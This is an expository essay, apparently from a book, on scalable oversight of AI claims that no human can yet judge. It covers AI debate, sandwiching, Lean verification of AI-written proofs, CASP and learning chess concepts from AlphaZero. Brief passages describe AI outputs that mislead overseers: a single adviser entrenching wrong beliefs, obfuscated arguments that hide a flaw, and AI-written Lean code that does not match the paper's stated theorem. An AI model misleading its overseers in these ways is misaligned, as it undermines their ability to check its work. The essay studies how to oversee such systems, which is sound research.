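Debate extends the idea of narrowing a question. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An organiser assigns each of two copies of a strong AI model one of two possible answers to a question. Each copy writes an argument, then reads the other's and replies, for a fixed number of rounds. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. If the organiser uses debate to train the models, the winner earns a reward, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's errors.

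A false answer should have a weak point somewhere, and the opponent can lead the judge to it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, far more than the judge can check. One debater divides it into ten parts, and the other picks the part it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen part, and after three rounds in total they reach a single step, which is all the judge needs to check.

Early experiments in 2022 found no benefit from short debates. In the best-known positive result, from 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not see. AI models that could read the stories debated the answers and could quote from the text. The human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) used questions with no hidden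 text, judges did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

Later experiments looked at judges who start with a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate or the arguments of a single AI adviser. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of the debates and 22.9% of the sessions with an adviser. When these people started out wrong and stayed wrong, the adviser also tended to make them more confident.

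In the latest large test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. For each subject they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not significant.

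This improvement is real but modest. The judges began below the 50% that guessing would give because the researchers had deliberately included many with mistaken beliefs. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The judges with a single adviser also started from a higher level, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues then asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance.

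AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human panels improved most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined the judges' answers by weighted voting. Discussion was riskier. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave in more often than minorities with the wrong one, while in diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often.

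In all these experiments, somebody already knew the answer, and the debaters usually had access to it through a hidden text or what they had learned in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Debate therefore seems to work mostly by passing on the debaters' knowledge. It could help an editor who lacks a specialist when the models know what the specialist knows. If the models lack that knowledge too, the judge could still benefit from seeing a flaw in the reasoning, but these experiments provide little evidence of how often that happens.

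### When neither debater can find the error

Debate can also fail when the debaters can judge the conclusion. Suppose a debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that has exactly one wrong step. Its opponent is sure the conclusion is false but cannot work out which step to attack, and a random guess would be right only 1% of the time. The debater who wrote the argument may not know where the error is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

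The judge then has no good rule for deciding. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent cannot point to an error, a long false argument will usually win. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims it contains an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, including a sound one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a protocol that changes the opponent's job. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then dispute any of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The debaters earn rewards in every round, depending on how well the estimates hold up.

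In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. Suppose the prover claims that one of these estimates is too low, and its score is the step's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) minus the estimate. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if the step is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so it cannot profit unless it can identify the wrong step. If it can, the error is no longer hidden from both debaters. The estimates also give the judge reason to doubt the conclusion. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

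But the same estimates would also hurt an honest prover whose 100 steps are all true. The honest prover could win only 0.01 by challenging a step, so the estimator loses little by being slightly too doubtful about everything. The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, that a true claim must have at least one argument that still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong. A conclusion that needs any three of five independent pieces of evidence is stable. If each piece has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that at least three are sound is above 99.99%. A long derivation in which every step is essential is not stable. Mathematical proofs often have this form, though a computer can sometimes check them step by step.

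The protocol also assumes that the two debaters have similar computing power and argue nearly as well as they can, and that the judge can answer the small questions at the end. The last assumption is hardest to meet for a new phenomenon. A debate about Weber's gravitational waves would soon have reached the question of whether an electrical pulse acts on a metal cylinder as a gravitational wave would. That question is short and clear, but in 1972 no judge could have checked the answer against a known wave.

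### Testing oversight with experts on both sides

Researchers need a way to measure whether a method such as debate works. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed one in 2021 that became known as sandwiching. The name refers to the model's position between non-experts, who know less about a subject than it does, and experts, who can still judge its work. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Irving and Amanda Askell had described a similar idea in 2019.

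The non-experts first try to get reliable answers from the model, using the oversight method and no help from experts. They may try several times, until they believe that they have succeeded. The experts then grade the result and compare it with what they could achieve by supervising the model themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this measure to software, with people who cannot fully specify or check what they want from a model. A method's score can be written as

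share of the gap closed = (assisted non-experts − unaided non-experts) / (experts − unaided non-experts).

On the GPQA science questions, experts scored 65% and outsiders 34%. If a new method raised the outsiders' score to 55%, it would close 68% of the 31-point gap.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions after talking to an unreliable AI assistant. The people did better than the assistant alone and better than they had without it. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they could tell when people had been right to trust the assistant.

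Sandwiching cannot be run on a claim that no expert can judge. Non-experts could still work with the model and become confident in the result, but nobody could grade it, so the formula would lack scores for both experts and assisted non-experts. Anyone who relies on assisted non-experts to judge such a claim has to assume that the method works as well there as in fields with an answer key.

### What could support the extrapolation

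Researchers could first measure how a method's benefit changes as claims move further from what people know. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited in *Confirmation bias*, studied how oversight changes as the supervised model becomes more capable. A similar study could vary the claims instead, using Sourati and Evans's expert density to sort claims that span fields. Suppose debate raised non-experts' accuracy by 20 points where density was 10%, by 12 points where it was 1%, and by 4 points where it was 0.1%. The method would then probably help little where density was zero. If the benefit stayed near 20 points throughout, it would be much more reasonable to extrapolate it to claims with no experts.

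Researchers could also choose questions that experiments have not yet settled, since a model may have learned the answers to older ones in training. Non-experts would judge new claims with a model's help, record their verdicts, and wait for the results. Experiments would then check the verdicts in place of the missing experts, but the claims that get settled within a few years are likely to be the easier ones.

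A further test would use questions on which the models do no better than guessing. If debate still improved a judge's accuracy, it would be doing more than passing on what the models had learned. Otherwise, researchers would know that the method stops working roughly where the models' knowledge ends.

Cases where the experts were wrong would be especially useful. An oversight method that helps non-experts agree with experts will also help them repeat the experts' mistakes. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1982, show it Shechtman's diffraction patterns and have non-experts judge a debate about them. This model would have much less text to learn from than current ones, so a failure would be hard to interpret, but a success would be good evidence that the method can go beyond what experts believe.

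It would also help if judges could tell when the method was failing. Carro and colleagues found that people who were highly confident after a debate were more often right. If this held for less familiar claims, users could rely on confident verdicts and set the others aside. But confidence might stay high while accuracy falls, as happened to some people who listened to a single adviser about COVID-19.

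These tests would support some extrapolations better than others. A claim that falls between two fields or involves unfamiliar chemistry can be checked later, once someone has learned both fields or a laboratory has made the compound. A debate's verdict on a new phenomenon, however confident, cannot be checked until scientists agree on a test.

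## What can be checked without understanding the claim?

Mathematicians agree that a proof is correct if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A computer can check this even for a proof that no person understands, a process called formal verification. Experimental science has looser equivalents, such as comparing an AI system's predictions with unpublished measurements, or measuring whether a device does what its designers want. Reviewers have to understand the test and what a pass means, but not how the AI system reached its result.

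### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. It treats every statement as a type, the kind of label that marks a value as a number or a piece of text in an ordinary programming language. A proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n is a function that takes a number, such as 7, and returns a proof that 7 + 0 = 7. If a later step needs a proof that 8 + 0 = 8 and the author supplies the one for 7, the types don't match and Lean reports an error.

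Lean does this work in two parts, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The large elaborator translates what a person or an AI writes into a long proof in a very simple language, and the small kernel checks that proof step by step. A mistake in the elaborator can't by itself get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces.

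The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, that exploited a kernel bug. The conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's developers, in a report quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they issued a fix one hour after receiving a short version of the faulty proof. Such bugs are serious because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove every statement.

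Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Agreement between kernels is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between AI reviewers. A kernel doesn't need any knowledge of the subject, while several AI models may all lack the same piece of it.

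### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the theorem says. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

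`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

A line of Lean can state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, says that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. Suppose someone writes this in Lean using only natural numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0, as does 4/n for every n above 4. Setting x, y and z to 2 then solves every case above n = 4, and n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines that has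 nothing to do with the real conjecture.

Errors are less likely if a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which human experts check. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), but many subjects need definitions that it lacks. Buzzard describes a proposal that uses more than 10,000 lines of extra code just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean.

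Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof, but the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

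The proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be no harder to prove, so the proof would not expose the mistake. Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving familiar facts about the object it describes. Reviewers could not do this for an object that an AI system has just invented, because there would be no familiar facts about it.

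### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Their proof combined a long written argument with computer calculations that nobody could repeat by hand.

*Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka. They could not fully check the computer calculations, and there was no record of how often referees who feel 99% certain are right.

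Hales decided to have a computer check everything. He announced Flyspeck in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. His team used older proof assistants that work on the same principle as Lean. The formal proof confirmed the referees' opinion, although Hales and his colleagues had published corrections to the original text in 2010. Readers still had to trust the formal statement and the software, but other people could examine both without reading the proof.

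The work went slowly because people had to translate every step, which required understanding it. AI systems have since taken over most of the translation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At Flyspeck's pace, writing that many lines would have taken about 520 work-years. This comparison exaggerates the difference because AI systems often write more code than they need. People and programs later pruned another AI-written proof, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

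### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, other proofs of it and its consequences. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published what it considered significant, and the advisory group it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

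Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. These numbers count only the problems that readers and OpenAI noticed early on, so they are a poor guide to how many of the manuscripts are wrong.

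According to Techno-Science, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but he warns that the code doesn't always prove the paper's claims. For about 38 of the 290 theorems he counts as having code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem matches only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this corollary impressive in itself and notes that OpenAI never said the code proved the full conjecture.

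By 12 November, nobody had systematically tested the rest. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had no reason to expect the tests to fail. He is probably right about the theorems that have a matching formal statement, but that doesn't help with the 400 or so manuscripts that have no Lean code. If each took a specialist a month to read, reading them all would take about 33 years, and some would need specialists who are hard to find.

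### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

A month before this release, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can "blow up" in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's answer that such a flow can sometimes blow up. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as the problem's official wording permits. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof.

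Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They illustrate how this happens with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. Asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

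A similar difference appears in a step of the Navier–Stokes proof that bounds the size of one function and its derivatives by those of another. According to the paper, four additional derivatives of the second function are enough. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. In another step, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, because the Lean code supports only the theorem. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. That result concerns every possible text, so it doesn't prevent mathematicians from comparing a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

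The mismatch matters little for whether the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. But mathematicians who want to use the ideas in OpenAI's paper still have to check its arguments themselves.

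### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge announced a second result on the same day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis says that all but the well-understood zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

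The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared the proof correct. In the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they went through four checks that Buzzard had proposed the week before:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, so Alpöge had not written it himself.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
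- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several kernels accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, which assumes only set theory, that they can't accept a false theorem.

The volunteers ran the kernels on an inert copy, in case the original code contained something malicious. One kernel took 28 minutes, according to Xataka.

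The Riemann Hypothesis is especially well suited to this kind of check because its statement takes one line and experts had agreed on it long before the proof existed. Even so, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". On 22 November, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

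The Yang–Mills problem needed more expertise. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the first half of the Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October 2026 and asked five outside physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

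The physicists could do this because they knew what it means for such a theory to exist, a question that physicists and mathematicians had worked on for decades. They needed domain knowledge for the statement but not for the proof. Outsiders who think the physicists misread the problem can examine the published statement and dispute it.

### Predicting protein structures blind

Scientists can't settle an experimental claim by logic alone, but they can ask for predictions before the answer is public. The organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have run such a test on protein structures every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which laboratories can measure with X-rays or electron microscopes. The organisers ask laboratories for the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes have not yet been published. Teams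 predict the shapes from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score, GDT_TS, is an average of four percentages. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and count the amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a protein has 200 amino acids and a prediction places 120 of them within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 170 within 2, 190 within 4 and all 200 within 8, its score is the average of the four percentages, (60 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4 = 85. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, when the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to an experiment. Nobody could trace why the network had placed a given atom where it did, but the assessors could score its predictions without knowing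 this.

Unlike the planted signals at LIGO, CASP's answers come from nature, so they can include shapes that nobody would have thought to invent. But they include only proteins that laboratories could measure. AlphaFold's reported CASP results cover 87 protein domains, which are the units assessors divide the targets into. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

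Even a perfect score on 87 domains would leave room for many failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, or 3.4% for 87 trials. A 3.4% failure rate across 200 million predictions would mean nearly 7 million wrong structures. This calculation also assumes that the contest proteins were a random sample of the 200 million, which they were not.

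Some proteins are unlike those the CASP contest usually includes. *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (Chakravarty and Porter, 2022) tested proteins that have two stable shapes and switch between them. In 94% of the predictions, AlphaFold found one of the shapes and missed the other. A biologist who relies on a model with an excellent CASP record could still be misled about how such a protein works.

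### Devices that work for unknown reasons

Engineers can often judge a device by measuring what it does. In 2006, the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission carried antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm, which varied and selected bent-wire designs much as USPEX does with crystal structures. The final shape resembles a twisted paper clip, and few engineers would have drawn it. But they could test it like any other antenna, by measuring its signal strength in every direction.

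An earlier experiment shows what such a test can miss. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. After a few thousand generations, the circuit did this very well. Some of the chip's cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. Its performance also dropped when he loaded it onto a different part of the chip, or when the temperature left the roughly 10 °C range in which it had evolved. The circuit apparently relied on physical quirks of that particular piece of silicon.

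Thompson's measurements were sound, but they covered only the conditions he tried. Suppose a device's behaviour might depend on ten conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage and nearby electronics, each with five possible levels. Testing every combination would take 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, measurements. An engineer who understands the circuit can skip most of these measurements because she knows which conditions matter, but without that understanding she has to guess which tests to run.

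A chip's performance can be measured even if nobody fully understands its design. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used deep learning to design wireless chips with strange layouts, then built them and measured strong performance. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand the designs, and warned that the method can produce faulty arrangements that human designers still need to correct. Measuring a sample chip catches many such faults, but not those that appear only after two years of use.

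### Novelty and importance

None of these tests can settle whether a result is new. Lean would accept a theorem that someone else had proved a century ago. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten open problems, for each of which the model also wrote a Lean certificate. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. This objection would stand even if all the proofs were valid.

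A formal check also can't confirm how a result came about. OpenAI said nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland considers such claims unverified until people can use the model to reproduce the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Judging a claim's importance requires understanding the subject. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that he thought mathematicians learned nothing about mathematics from it. They had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas, but in November nobody could say whether Alpöge's did. An AI system that wrote thousands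 of correct theorems about arbitrary objects would pass every formal check but might contribute nothing anyone wanted to know.

Formalisation can help people to understand a proof if they do it with that aim. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his theorems, about which he still had small doubts. Johan Commelin led a team that confirmed it with only minor corrections. According to Lean (2026), the team used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof without fully understanding it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort of this kind, but fear that racing to formalise everything as quickly as possible would more likely do lasting damage.

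### Duede on opaque models

The philosopher Eamon Duede, who wrote with Evans about collective certainty in science, argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists can have good reasons to believe a neural network's result even if they can't follow how the network produced it. Many philosophers had worried that they couldn't. Duede relies on an old distinction between discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and justification, which is the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, but chemists believe in the ring because of later evidence, regardless of whether the daydream was reliable.

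One of Duede's cases comes from a 2021 collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians who study knots. The researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of its geometry. They looked at which measurements affected the predictions most and guessed a formula linking those measurements to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first guess, then proved a revised version. The proof never refers to the network, so the network's workings have no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

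This argument is convincing where scientists have another way to test the claim. Diffraction confirmed NaCl3 regardless of how USPEX had found it, and growth experiments could test a bacterium's need for phosphorus no matter who had proposed it. The Riemann proof extends the argument further than the knot theorem does, because people understood the knot proof but nobody has mastered the Riemann proof. Its 17 million lines are essentially opaque in Humphreys's terms, since nobody could follow them in a lifetime. Mathematicians can accept the result because they understand the kernels that checked it.

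Opacity can do harm even when every claim is testable in principle. If a system proposes 4,000 compounds and a laboratory can make 40, the system's ranking decides which 1% get tested. If the best compound is ranked 3,000th, nobody will find out. Chemists who could follow the system's reasons might notice that it ranks a whole class of compounds too low for a bad reason, such as a rule that fails at high pressure. The laboratory could also test a few low-ranked compounds at random to estimate what the ranking misses, though this would use some of its 40 places.

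Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat a model's output as evidence in itself. Biologists do this when they use AlphaFold's predicted structure for a protein that no laboratory has measured. They are relying on AlphaFold's record in a structure-prediction contest, which is useful only if the protein resembles the ones tested there. Duede argued in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the usual grounds for trusting scientific instruments and human experts do not fully explain why anyone should trust deep learning, and that philosophers still have to work out what would.

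For a new phenomenon, the independent justification that Duede's argument depends on may not exist. Suppose a network trained on particle detector data flags a pattern that fits no known theory, and physicists disagree about how to test for it. They are caught in the experimenters' regress, and the network's output is their main evidence. Knowing what the network responded to would help, because the source might be a faulty sensor. Physicists could still run a blind test like the one Robert Wood used against N-rays. The test could expose a false claim, but passing it would not show that the phenomenon was real.

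## What can be done with a claim that nobody can yet judge?

Some claims will remain undecided after every available review and test. In the meantime, scientists could train people to judge such a claim, go by how often its source has been right before, publish it with enough detail for somebody to check later, or use it only where a mistake would do little harm.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

One way to fill a gap in domain knowledge is to learn from the machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

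AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates possible moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses those ratings to explore lines of play. In each position, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had explored and ranked lower. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that the network represented this concept as a direction among the numbers in one of its layers. Let z⁺ be those numbers for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ the numbers for the matching position in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

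v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. They favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

To find the vectors worth teaching, the researchers showed example positions for each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if that version then chose the full program's moves more often in new positions, and 2.4% of the candidates passed. They then kept only the concepts that were easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

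Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and solved a second set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each set | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
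|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the next four. Another player found the right move for a different concept before studying it but missed a similar one afterwards.

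Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.04, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But there was no control group that solved both sets without seeing the calculations, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied.

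### Why science is harder to teach this way

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because chess ideas are much easier to check than ideas at the frontier of science or medicine. A grandmaster who doubts an idea can test it against a strong program the same evening, and the rules determine who wins. AlphaZero can also supply as many examples as a student needs. A chemist learning an AI system's idea about an unfamiliar class of compounds might wait months for each example, and a synthesis might fail because the procedure was wrong, even if the idea was right.

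The pupils also had little to learn, since they were among the best players in the world and the new concepts mostly combined familiar ones in unusual ways. The researchers had already discarded every concept that their test network could not learn. A laboratory can't discard a claim about a new phenomenon just because the claim is hard to teach.

A bigger problem is that people who learn from a machine may also learn its mistakes. The puzzle scores show how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable measure of success in chess because thousands of games have established how strong the program is. In a science without such a record, reviewers trained by a machine would tend to approve its claims whether or not they were true.

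Teaching is more promising for claims that span two fields, since a student can learn each field from people and experiments that do not depend on the machine. This takes years, so it makes more sense for a steady stream of similar claims than for a single one. Some mathematicians want to make that effort. In October 2026, 32 people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how AI should change mathematical research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities and funders prioritize training students and early-career mathematicians, and change which kinds of scholarly work they reward. It also warns that many of the changes may temporarily add to the workload of existing staff, who have the knowledge to pass on.

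### Judging the source instead of the claim

Someone who can't judge a claim may still be able to judge whoever made it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies can mislead, because some people are just skilled debaters. His warning applies strongly to language models, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not the reply is sound.

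Agreement is useful only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X endorses a claim, and then expert Y does too. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements is

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)].

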